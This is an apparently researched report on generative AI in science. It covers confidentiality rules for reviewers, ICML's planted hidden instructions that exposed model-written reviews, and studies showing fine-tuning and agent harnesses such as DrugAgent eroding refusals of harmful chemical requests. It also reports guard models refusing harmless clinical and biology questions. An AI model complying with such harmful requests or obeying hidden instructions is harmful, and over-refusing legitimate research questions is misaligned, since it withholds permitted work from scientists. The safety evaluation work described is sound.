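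The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) releases many human genomes only to approved researchers. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on this data, including its weights, as a derivative of the data. Approved researchers may train such models if NIH has approved that use, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved. They must delete the models when the project closes, though they can ask to renew an expiring project to keep using a model. Entering the data into a public AI tool also breaks their agreement with NIH. NIH says in a related notice that it imposed these restrictions because models may memorise their training data and leak it.

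These limits apply until NIH issues fuller guidance. In December 2025, NIH (2025) asked for public comment on common rules for controlled-access data and on changes to its genomic policy. The March notice makes no exception for models trained with differential privacy, though they would be natural candidates for one.

Deleting a model prevents it from leaking data but also stops other scientists from rerunning the analysis. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to support reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments, which would let approved researchers repeat the work without taking the model elsewhere.

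### Confidential work without personal data

A filter that removes identifiers would not remove a grant proposal's main idea, which may be its most valuable part. NIH closes its grant review meetings to the public partly because the applications could disclose trade secrets or patentable material, according to a meeting notice (NIH, 2026).

NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. NIH reasons that nobody can guarantee where an AI tool sends, saves or uses the data. Reviewers must sign an agreement to comply, though NIH may grant exceptions for accessibility tools. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeats the prohibition. The National Science Foundation's *Notice to Research Community* is narrower and prohibits reviewers from uploading proposal content to AI tools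 the agency hasn't approved.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research across Europe, treats uploading a proposal to an online chatbot as a breach of confidentiality because it discloses the text to the company that runs the chatbot (*The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, 2026). Running a model on the reviewer's own computer avoids this, but the reviewer still can't use it to assess the proposal's merit or to summarise the proposal in place of reading it, because the ERC regards those tasks as the reviewer's own work.

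The machine-learning conference ICML let authors choose between two policies in 2026. The stricter one barred reviewers from using language models. The other let them give the paper to a model to help them understand it, but not to assess it. ICML allowed only tools that don't train on users' data and that limit how long they keep it, which included consumer subscriptions if the user had opted out of training. NeurIPS, another large conference, required reviewers for its position paper track to commit to not writing reviews with AI, because the submissions are confidential.

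The European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) apply to journal review as well as grants, though journals also have their own rules. The guidelines advise researchers not to use generative AI substantially in peer review, and not to upload unpublished work to an outside system without assurances that nobody will reuse it. For other people's personal data, researchers need consent or another lawful basis. The latest version also warns about other people's tools, such as an AI note-taker in a meeting. A visitor's note-taker could send details of an invention, before a patent application is filed, to a company that has no agreement with the laboratory.

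The main disagreement is whether sending a text to a provider is itself a breach or becomes one only when the provider keeps or reuses the text. The ERC takes the first view in its answer on public chatbots, and ICML takes the second in its more permissive policy. A reviewer could therefore use a subscription that ICML allows under that policy but the ERC would not accept.

### How ICML enforced its rule

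ICML rejected 497 papers after hiding instructions in submissions to detect reviews written by language models. The method worked because each submission carried a different instruction. For each one, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid a request to include both in the review. The chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion, so a review containing both phrases almost certainly came from a model that had processed that file. People then checked every flagged review. ICML estimates a 0.0001 probability of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the strict policy.

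The organisers flagged and deleted 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. These people had little excuse for breaking the policy they had accepted, since none of them had strongly preferred the one that allowed language models.

However, this method detects only a model's words in the review, so it would miss a reviewer who gave the confidential manuscript to a chatbot, read its explanation and then wrote the review alone. It also misses models that ignore the hidden request, though most models followed it more than 80% of the time in ICML's tests. The 1% is therefore a minimum for use of language models, and it does not measure how many manuscripts reached outside companies.

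### Copied wording and borrowed ideas

A reference checker can confirm that a cited paper exists, but it can't detect a source that the model should have cited and didn't. The simplest check for copied wording breaks the output into short runs of words and counts how many also appear in a source:

overlap = shared runs / all runs in the output.

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "Biochar raised maize yields by nine percent across all three seasons", and a model writes the same sentence with "over" in place of "across". The model's sentence has nine three-word sequences, and six of them also occur in the original, so the overlap is 67%. If the model had written "Treated plots produced 9% more maize on average", the overlap would be zero.

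Software that compares meanings could catch a paraphrase of someone else's work. It would also flag two teams that had independently reached the same result, and it can compare a model's output only with sources in its database. Checking for copyright infringement also differs from checking for plagiarism, because copyright generally protects wording and not facts or ideas, while academic rules require credit for ideas as well. A paraphrase with no citation may therefore be lawful and still be plagiarism.

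Pantha and colleagues suggest connecting models to citation databases and adding source tracking so that ideas can be traced. A system that retrieves papers can record which passages it gave the model. This record is useful evidence, but it doesn't show which passage, if any, led to the idea. No such record exists for an idea that came from the model's training. If a search finds an earlier paper with the same idea, the scientist should cite it as prior work, but the match doesn't prove that the model learned the idea from that paper.

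### Flagging an invention

Pantha and colleagues also propose that a system flag potentially patentable output and alert the user to seek protection. This is much harder than detecting copied text, because the system has to establish that nobody has disclosed the invention before, while a plagiarism checker has to find only one matching source. Patent offices usually keep new applications secret for 18 months, so even a perfect search of public documents could miss an earlier application.

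To be patented, an invention must be new and not obvious to a person skilled in the field. Obviousness is a matter of judgement, and experts often disagree about it. US courts have also held that an inventor must be human, so whether a model-assisted invention can be patented would depend on what the scientist contributed, which the model's output alone can't show. US copyright requires a human author, so it would also depend on the person's contribution.

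Searching an outside service for a new compound, even to protect the invention, may reveal the compound to the company that runs the service. In many countries, a public disclosure before filing a patent application can prevent the inventor from getting a patent. A private query may not count as a public disclosure, but a laboratory would be unwise to rely on that.

A more realistic guardrail could remind scientists to consult their university's patent office before sharing a draft that describes a new compound, device or process. The reminder would make no claim about patentability. It would produce many false alarms, but a short conversation would resolve most of them.

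### Local models, enclaves and contracts

Running a model on the laboratory's own computers prevents disclosure to an AI company. The European Commission recommends that research organisations, where possible, provide tools they govern themselves. Burkin's system ran on one workstation with a 16-gigabyte graphics card and took about 0.4 seconds per nursing note. But the laboratory has to maintain and secure the machine, and small models vary in quality. In Palacios and colleagues' test, the smallest model cut its output short and found fewer identifiers than an older specialised tool.

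A secure enclave is a controlled computing environment where approved researchers can analyse data but can't freely copy it out. Enclaves suit genomes and linked health records, which lose much of their value when all identifying information is removed. AMIA recommends them for such data, along with federated analysis, in which each institution keeps its own records and shares only results or model updates. These measures are hardest on smaller institutions, and AMIA warned NIH against prescriptive security standards that would burden them. Staff also need to check what leaves the enclave, including trained models, whose weights may contain memorised data.

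Contracts let laboratories use stronger models without having the hardware to run them. Palacios and colleagues processed real patients' notes through Amazon's cloud service under an agreement that prompts and outputs would not be kept or used for training. The ERC allows reviewers to use a university-run system on proposals under similar terms, provided the contract also rules out unauthorised access and the reviewer still does the evaluation. Negotiating such terms takes legal work, and if a breach reveals an invention, compensation can't make it secret again.

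A contract with a provider also doesn't replace permission from whoever controls the data. NIH prohibits its reviewers from using a language model to write critiques, however secure their subscription, and a geneticist still needs NIH's approval before training a model on controlled-access genomes.

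## What specialising a model or building an agent does to its safeguards

A laboratory that runs its own model can also adapt it to its field. It can train the model further on papers and worked answers (fine-tuning), write instructions that give it the role of an expert chemist, connect it to a collection of documents, or add tools such as a chemical database. Each of these changes can weaken the model's safeguards. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that make the model refuse dangerous requests. New instructions can change which requests look acceptable, because a question about a toxin's potency is more fitting for an expert chemist than for a general assistant. Retrieved documents can supply details that the model would otherwise have left out. A model with tools works through a request in several steps, and it may carry out every step even if it would have refused the whole request.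 These changes don't alter a separate guard model, but it now has to screen protein sequences and molecular notation as well as ordinary sentences.

### Specialised and general models in SciTrust 2.0

SciTrust 2.0, the study whose two hallucination detectors disagreed sharply, was designed mainly to compare models. Herron and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested four science-specialised models and three general ones. Developers trained Galactica and FORGE-L largely on scientific literature. SciGLM's developers fine-tuned it on physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, and Darwin's developers adapted an early Llama model to materials science and chemistry.

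The tests covered four properties. For truthfulness, the models answered multiple-choice science questions, logic problems and open-ended questions. For robustness, they answered misspelt and reworded versions of the questions. The safety tests measured how much hazardous knowledge the models had and how often they complied with harmful requests. For ethics, the models judged whether research scenarios were acceptable, in areas such as animal testing and data privacy. The table gives selected results, all from prompts without worked examples.

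| Model | Parameters | Science questions right | Logic answers, graded 0 to 1 | Complied with chemical and biological requests | Complied with cybercrime requests | Dual-use ethics scenarios right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Undisclosed | 97.1% | 0.71 | 0.0% | 18.5% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Undisclosed | 98.3% | 0.68 | 3.6% | 40.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 31.4% | 0.44 | 14.3% | 52.8% | 99.0% |
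| SciGLM-6B | 6 billion | 86.9% | 0.21 | 92.0% | 38.9% | 78.9% |
| Galactica-120B | 120 billion | 85.4% | 0.13 | 56.3% | 16.7% | 51.7% |
| FORGE-L | 25.6 billion | 14.9% | 0.09 | 69.6% | 16.7% | 44.9% |
| Darwin1.5-7B | 7 billion | 17.0% | 0.00 | 14.3% | 6.5% | 57.8% |

The general models did better overall. Three of the four specialised models complied with more than half of the chemical and biological requests, and on the ethics scenarios three scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. The main exception was cybercrime, where Darwin, Galactica and FORGE-L complied least often. Herron and colleagues suggest this may be because Darwin and Galactica know little about the subject.

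Some of the low scores probably reflect the format of the test. Llama 4 Scout got 31.4% of the science questions right without examples but 96.7% after seeing two worked examples, so it evidently had the knowledge. Two examples also raised Darwin's ethics score from 57.8% to 89.5%. FORGE-L had one of the smallest drops in accuracy on the altered questions, but it started below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its accuracy had little room to fall. It also scored 12% on hazardous biology questions, compared with 87% for o4-mini. Herron and colleagues interpret low scores on that test as less potential for misuse, but a vaccine laboratory needs much of the same knowledge.

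The study can't show that specialising a model makes it less trustworthy, because the specialised and general models also differ in age and size. Galactica dates from 2022 and FORGE-L from 2023, while the general models came out in 2025, and two of the specialised models are very small. Herron and colleagues mention no safety training for Galactica or FORGE-L, so these models may have had no refusal behaviour for specialisation to remove.

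The evaluation raises further doubts. GPT-4o wrote the open-ended questions, supplied the reference answers and graded the replies. It ranked o4-mini, another OpenAI model, first in every field. In chemistry, though, o4-mini came behind Claude, Llama 4 Scout and FORGE-L on a simple count of words shared with the reference answers. Ten scientists checked samples of the questions, but each rated only five question-answer pairs per stage of development. To save money, the researchers ran o4-mini and Claude once and the other models four times. The percentages reported for harmful requests imply that there were only 28 chemical and biological requests and 27 on cybercrime.

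On these results, a scientist choosing among the seven models in 2025 would usually have been better off with a general one, as Herron and colleagues advise. But to isolate the effect of specialisation, researchers would need to compare a model with a specialised version of the same model.

### What further training does to refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the first well-known comparison of this kind, which is now mainly of historical interest. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a general collection of harmless instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The share with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

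Fine-tuning of this kind adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(answer | instructions, question),

where the sum runs over the training examples. The loss falls as the example answers become more probable. If none of the examples is a refusal, nothing in the formula rewards the model for keeping the ability to refuse. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites later research that found safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which would make it easy to disturb.

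The best recent comparisons in a specialist field come from medicine. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 high-risk medical queries to 15 models. The general 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. Three medical models of the same size, built on Llama 3.1, gave unsafe answers to 4.8%, 23.9% and 61.2%. The training recipe seems to matter a great deal. The starting point may matter too, because a developer who starts with the raw version of Llama instead of the assistant has fewer refusals to preserve.

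Most other matched comparisons also found that specialised models were less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3 from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion, so greater size didn't prevent the decline. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found a medical version of Qwen3 8B worse than the original on every safety measure. These included a swap test for fairness, in which the medical version made biased judgments on 13 of 40 pairs and the original on 6. With so few pairs, chance could explain the gap on this test.

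*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found mixed effects and no significant overall benefit from medical training. Several medical families were less safe than their base models, but UltraMedical was consistently safer. In the test by Li and colleagues, however, an UltraMedical model was the worst of the three Llama models, with 61.2% unsafe answers. The two studies used different tasks and may have used different versions of UltraMedical. A laboratory can't assume that a medical model that did well on one safety test will do well on another.

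### Restoring lost refusals

The simplest remedy is to include refusals of harmful requests in the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful replies fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Using 500 or 1,000 examples made little further difference. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safeguards as forgetting and adapts continual-learning methods, which developers use to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones.

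Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repair the model after fine-tuning instead. They start with the original model and compute

r = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests.

The result is a direction r in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing. An edit to the fine-tuned model's weights then changes a layer's output from h to h + βr. The factor β depends on how closely h resembles the activity that harmful requests produce, so the edit should change the output very little for ordinary requests.

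In a medical version of Google's Gemma 2, this method reduced compliance with harmful medical requests from 20.0% to 5.4%. In a finance version of Llama 2, it reduced compliance with harmful financial requests only from 8.5% to 7.1%. Across five models, refusals of harmless requests rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 7.5 to 94 points for the other methods tested. But the harmless requests were everyday instructions, so this result is weak evidence of how the models would handle borderline research questions. The method requires access to the model's weights, and Chhabra and colleagues tested it only on small models from 2023 and 2024.

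Chhabra and colleagues' results also show why a safety test needs requests from the model's own field. Before the repair, a medical version of Llama 2 complied with none of 100 general harmful requests but with 28.8% of harmful medical requests. A hospital that ran only the general test would have missed this. They don't give the original Llama 2's rate on the medical requests, so fine-tuning may not account for the full 28.8%.

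### Guard models and specialist notation

Fine-tuning a model can't erase the training of a separate guard model, which has its own weights, but the guard may still misjudge specialist material. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on 631 requests to design toxin-like proteins and 300 requests to design harmless ones. Two were general guard models, Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Two others were small classifiers that the researchers trained on the same 600 protein-design requests, one starting from a general language model and the other from one trained on biomedical papers. The table shows the results with each guard in front of Gemini 3 Flash.

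| Guard | Harmful requests refused | Harmless protein requests refused | Biology exam questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 1.8% | 94.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28.2% | 9.3% | 94.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 85.1% | 11.3% | 94.0% |
| Trained classifier, general starting model | 97.5% | 0.7% | 55.5% |
| Trained classifier, biomedical starting model | 98.9% | 1.0% | 93.2% |

Both trained classifiers caught nearly all the harmful requests and rarely blocked harmless protein requests. But the one without biomedical knowledge apparently blocked so many ordinary biology questions that Gemini's exam score fell to 55.5%. A laboratory that had tested the classifiers only on protein design would have missed this problem. The training and test requests came from the same protein database, which probably made the task easier. When the researchers reworded the harmful requests, the better classifier's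 catch rate fell to 92.0%.

Checking the output is harder, because most readers can't tell from its letters that a protein sequence is dangerous. Quan and colleagues asked five language models to judge the sequences, and the best recognised only 17.5% of those that biological software had flagged. The flags were also predictions, which the researchers didn't test in a laboratory.

General guards may do better when the request is in ordinary prose. In the medical test by Li and colleagues, a small Llama Guard model blocked 98.6% of the high-risk queries but also 7.4% of 1,000 harmless clinical questions. One of these asked how intensive-care staff could prevent two sedating drugs from slowing a patient's breathing. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions but missed more than half of the high-risk ones.

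Chemistry guards have to judge both the compound and what the user wants to do with it. *ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives these jobs to separate programs. One compares the molecule with official lists and known hazards, and the other classifies the request as describing, protecting against, making or obtaining the substance. The system let through 98.3% of requests for descriptions or protective advice. It automatically allowed none of the requests to make or obtain a risky compound, but it also stopped or held for review 25.1% of requests to make or obtain harmless comparison compounds.

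### Instructions and retrieved documents

Instructions can change a model's behaviour as much as training can. Quan and colleagues added a general safety instruction to three models. With it, GPT-OSS-120B refused 94.3% of the harmful protein requests, up from 2.7%, and 18.2% of the harmless ones, up from 0.4%. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of the harmful requests rose from 0.2% to 56.1%, but Gemini 3 Flash's rose only from 6.7% to 12.5%. Because the effect varies this much between models, developers can't assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with its replacement. Since one added instruction can have such a large effect, an instruction to act as a helpful expert could plausibly make some models refuse less.

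Retrieval bases a model's answers on documents the laboratory has chosen, but this may not make the model safer. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that models answering from retrieved documents kept many of their unsafe answers and added new ones, even when the documents seemed harmless. The models that were safest without retrieval mostly remained the safest with it. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) re-examines the 2025 findings and the definition of an unsafe document. It also raises the possibility that some models appear safe with retrieval only because they are bad at extracting information from documents. If so, a model that is better at this could be less safe with the same collection.

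### The same model in five scientific agents

An agent harness combines instructions, tools and repeated calls to the model, usually without changing its weights. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four OpenAI models, alone and in each of five scientific harnesses, on 50 requests to change a compound in ways that would make it more harmful. The table shows the results for plainly worded requests. The researchers sent each request three times and counted it if any answer was harmful.

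| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 complied with one of 50 harmful requests on its own and with 10, 12 and 36 in three of the harnesses, while STELLA and CACTUS barely changed the number. These figures count a request if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer, so they are higher than single-attempt figures would be. The increase in DrugAgent is also large when measured by individual attempts, with harmful answers on 50.0% of them, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.2 on its own.

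A harness can make a model more capable without making it less safe. The STELLA harness raised GPT-5.2's score on 50 difficult science questions from 62% to 76% and left its compliance with harmful requests unchanged. DrugAgent lowered the score to 28% and produced by far the most harmful answers.

GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused only 46.0% of the time on its own and 8.7% in DrugAgent, so its steady results, though encouraging, don't show that it reliably refused. The refusal count relied on keywords and could have missed some refusals. Other answers may have been incomplete or chemically wrong, and Lee and colleagues warn that such errors are unlikely to keep protecting people as models improve.

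The study shows that a harness can weaken a model's safeguards, but not how often this happens in science. All 50 requests concerned one kind of chemistry task, and all four models came from one company. GPT-5.5 judged every answer, including its own, and no chemist checked whether the harmful suggestions would work. Lee and colleagues don't know which part of a harness causes the change. It could be the instructions, the extra context, the tools, the repeated calls to the model or the way the software coordinates them.

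### Testing the assembled agent

Lee and colleagues recommend testing the agent in the form people will use, with harmful requests from its own field. Developers should also give the same requests to the model alone, because otherwise they can't tell whether a weakness came from the model or the harness. They should repeat the test whenever they change the model, the instructions, the tools or the software that coordinates them, since the cause of a weakness isn't known and any of these changes might matter.

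A laboratory could keep a fixed set of requests and run it after each update. Fifty requests are enough to reveal a jump from 2% to 72%, but not to show that a system is safe. If none of n requests produces a harmful answer, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly

3 / n,

provided the requests are representative. For 50 requests, that is 6%. Bringing the limit down to 1% would take about 300.

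The set should also include legitimate research questions, because a harness can make a model refuse more often. In ChemToolAgent, GPT-6-Luna's explicit refusals of the harmful requests rose from 46.0% to 64.7%. Lee and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that look dangerous, so their results don't show whether the agent would also refuse more legitimate questions from toxicologists.

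## Keeping answers current as findings change

An assistant's answer can be correct when developers train its model and wrong a year later. Pantha and colleagues propose a guardrail they call "time sensitivity", which compares answers with up-to-date sources. The signs to look for in that comparison depend on how the answer went out of date.

A model's answer may be out of date because a result or event came after its knowledge cutoff. Guangming Daily's *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026) describes a Chinese research team whose AI tool wrote that the country's carbon market was about to launch. The market had opened in 2021, and nobody on the team noticed the mistake. In other cases, new evidence reverses a finding, although the older papers remain honest records of what researchers knew. A journal may also retract a paper because of an error, misconduct or another serious problem. An organisation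 may revise a guideline or dataset, so the old version is genuine but no longer applies.

A search for newer work can find late results and reversals, but it may miss a retraction because a retracted paper can remain online with its text unchanged. The system therefore also has to check a register of retractions and, for guidelines and datasets, the version history.

### Why a cutoff is not one date

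Companies usually publish a single cutoff date for a model, but its knowledge doesn't stop evenly at that date. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested this by measuring perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(token)),

where n is the number of tokens and p(token) is the probability the model gave to each. Text that closely resembles the training data tends to have a low perplexity. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month that each model predicted best. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted the versions from 2019.

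Old text entered the training data because new web crawls contain many old pages and software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. The effective cutoff also varied by source. For *New York Times* articles, the effective cutoff of three older models matched the date of their last web crawl. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but any model trained on web pages can have the same problem with old text.

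Older findings have also had more time to spread. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched the open training data of the OLMo 2 model for the titles of medical reviews and found fewer mentions of the more recent ones. A model trained on a new conclusion may still repeat the old one because the old one appeared far more often in its training data.

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similarly gradual decline. They used a language model to turn differences between old and new clinical guidelines into 721 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. The models did much worse when a question asked what an older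 guideline had recommended, which a researcher interpreting an old trial might need to know.

### Conclusions that changed

Vladika and colleagues built their main test from Cochrane reviews, which combine the trials on a medical question. Researchers update these reviews as new trials appear. For 512 questions, the verdict had changed between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Eight models answered from memory, and 32% to 41% of their answers matched the outdated verdict.

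These figures are weaker evidence that the models tend to give outdated answers than they seem. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would pick the outdated one a third of the time. Most of the models also scored about as badly against the old verdicts as against the new ones. The test shows more clearly that the models couldn't recall the current conclusion than that they favored the previous one. Newer models have since replaced all eight, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

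Adding the top PubMed search result to the prompt raised the F1 scores of five of the models by 3 to 16 points, but the best still reached only 42 out of 100. More elaborate searching doesn't always help. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with two sets of research tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni. On current guidelines, ToolUniverse raised GPT-5's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while Biomni lowered it by 3.2. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by about one point with either set. In one failure, the agent found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents that conflicted with it.

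A model that has a new guideline may still fail to use it properly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by giving them an old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The table shows how four of them handled 1,709 revisions.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
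|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical model) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

An answer can reflect a change in guidance but leave out part of it. For example, if a new guideline limits a drug to patients under 65 with healthy kidneys, an answer might give the age limit but omit the kidney condition. Such omissions can be dangerous. Two clinicians checked 300 of the answers and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong.

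GPT-5 identified the revisions and graded the answers, which could have biased the results, but the clinicians found an even wider gap between recognising a change and including it fully. Telling Qwen to put the updated evidence first reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but barely affected the share that included the whole change. GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest model in these tests, though OpenAI has since released GPT-6.

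### Whether models notice retractions

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the research quality of 217 widely discussed articles from their titles and abstracts, 30 times each. Journals had retracted most of the articles, and the rest had corrections or other known concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned these problems. When tested on 61 claims from retracted articles, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", the model affirmed them about two thirds of the time.

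That model is now superseded, and the rating prompt didn't ask about retraction, so the model may have had this information without reporting it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models whether 161 of the same articles had been retracted. All had been, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. Working offline, GPT-OSS 120B identified 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%, usually giving wrong reasons. Given the full text of papers that had not been retracted, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 clear answers. A retraction reported by such a model is therefore worth following up, but the models miss so many that a "no" is almost useless.

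Chatbots are more likely to wrongly flag a paper as retracted when its author has had other papers retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test of 21 chatbots on a list of 132 papers: 50 retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, 50 of his unretracted papers, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers but only about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, so his reputation may have influenced their answers.

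Tools that search the web can look up a retraction, but they often don't. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant papers and a summary of the article, then whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the articles.

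Three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't get all five right for any article. Their overviews included the retracted article without a warning in six to eight of the 15 cases. Consensus had done well in Aaron Tay's check for invented references, so a tool can avoid inventing references and still recommend retracted papers. The sample was small, and the companies have updated their tools since.

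The problem persisted in October 2026, when McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) reported in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* that they had asked ChatGPT for a trustworthy article on TIGIT, a protein that helps regulate the immune system. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation" to use, although the journal had retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data.

### A currency check

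Models can often choose the corrected version of a text over the original if the versions are labeled. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each passage came with its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. The labels made the task easy, and Gracia didn't run this test on scientific papers, but software can attach similar labels to them.

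A currency check could supply this information in five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims and record the date of the evidence for each. For a review, this is the date of its last literature search, which may be well before publication.
2. Search again for each claim, ranking results by publication date as well as relevance.
3. Look up every source in a retraction register, such as the Retraction Watch database that Crossref distributes.
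4. Look for later work that revises the claim, including corrections, new versions of the same review or guideline, and papers that cite it.
5. Rewrite the claim to match the current evidence, check that no condition is missing and state the date to which the answer holds.

A simple way to rank results in the second step is

score = relevance × 2^(−age / h),

where h is the number of years in which a paper's score halves.

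The changed verdicts collected by Vladika and colleagues include one on long-term antibiotics for children with repeat urinary infections. Suppose an assistant answers from the 2011 Cochrane review, which called for large, well-designed trials to find out whether the treatment works. The check dates this claim to 2011 and searches again. If the 2011 review has a relevance of 0.95, the 2019 version has 0.90 and h is ten years, their scores in 2026 are 0.34 and 0.55, so the newer version ranks first. It would have ranked second on relevance alone.

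The program then looks up both versions in the register. If neither has been retracted, it treats the 2019 version as replacing the 2011 one, because the 2019 version updates the same review. According to the 2019 review, long-term antibiotics may reduce the risk of another infection in children who have already had one, but the benefit may be small and the treatment increases microbial resistance. An answer that stated only "antibiotics prevent repeat infections" would fail the last step even though it used the right review. The corrected answer should include these qualifications, the date of the review's last search and the date the system last checked for newer findings.

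The verdict changed from "not enough information" to "supported". This is a smaller change than one from yes to no, but moving from too little evidence to a clear verdict was the most common kind of change in the dataset.

### Where the check fails

Ranking by date can favour a new paper over a better one. In the antibiotics example, a small 2025 trial with a relevance of 0.80 would score 0.75 and outrank the 2019 review, even though the review combines several trials. Vladika and colleagues suggest ranking evidence by quality as well as recency. It would also help to replace a review automatically when a newer version of it is published, but have a person decide whether a new trial changes the conclusion, since a review isn't out of date just because a recent study disagrees with it.

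Databases lag behind new work, so even a search run today may miss recent findings. Retractions can also take time to appear. Gracia examined a sample of 397 retracted papers and found that the index OpenAlex had flagged 392 of them, but journals had retracted all 397 at least two years earlier, so the result doesn't show how quickly new retractions appear. A retraction register also can't flag a paper until the journal retracts it, which took about nine years for the TIGIT paper.

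Matching a paper to its retraction notice can fail because some journals publish the notice as a separate document with its own DOI. Thelwall and colleagues therefore matched records by title as well as DOI. Some duplicates remained because databases recorded hyphens and Greek letters differently.

Authors may change a result between the preprint and the journal article, and a search may return only the preprint. If the journal later retracts the article, the preprint may carry no notice. A checker should link the two versions, compare any number to be quoted across them, and apply any retraction warning to both.

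Retracted findings also remain in copies and in later papers. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. In the OpenAlex sample, 53% of the retracted papers were cited in work published at least a year after the retraction. A review that includes a fabricated trial may carry no warning, so a checker should also look up the papers that its sources cite.

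*Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) reports that journals later retracted 0.27% of biomedical papers that cited one retracted paper, compared with 0.035% of those that cited none. But a program that flagged every paper with at least one such citation would have flagged 218,561 papers, of which journals later retracted 683, or 0.3%. It would also have missed 84% of the later retractions. A citation to a retracted paper is a reason to read the passage and see whether the author relies on the paper or criticises it, but not a reason to discard the whole source.

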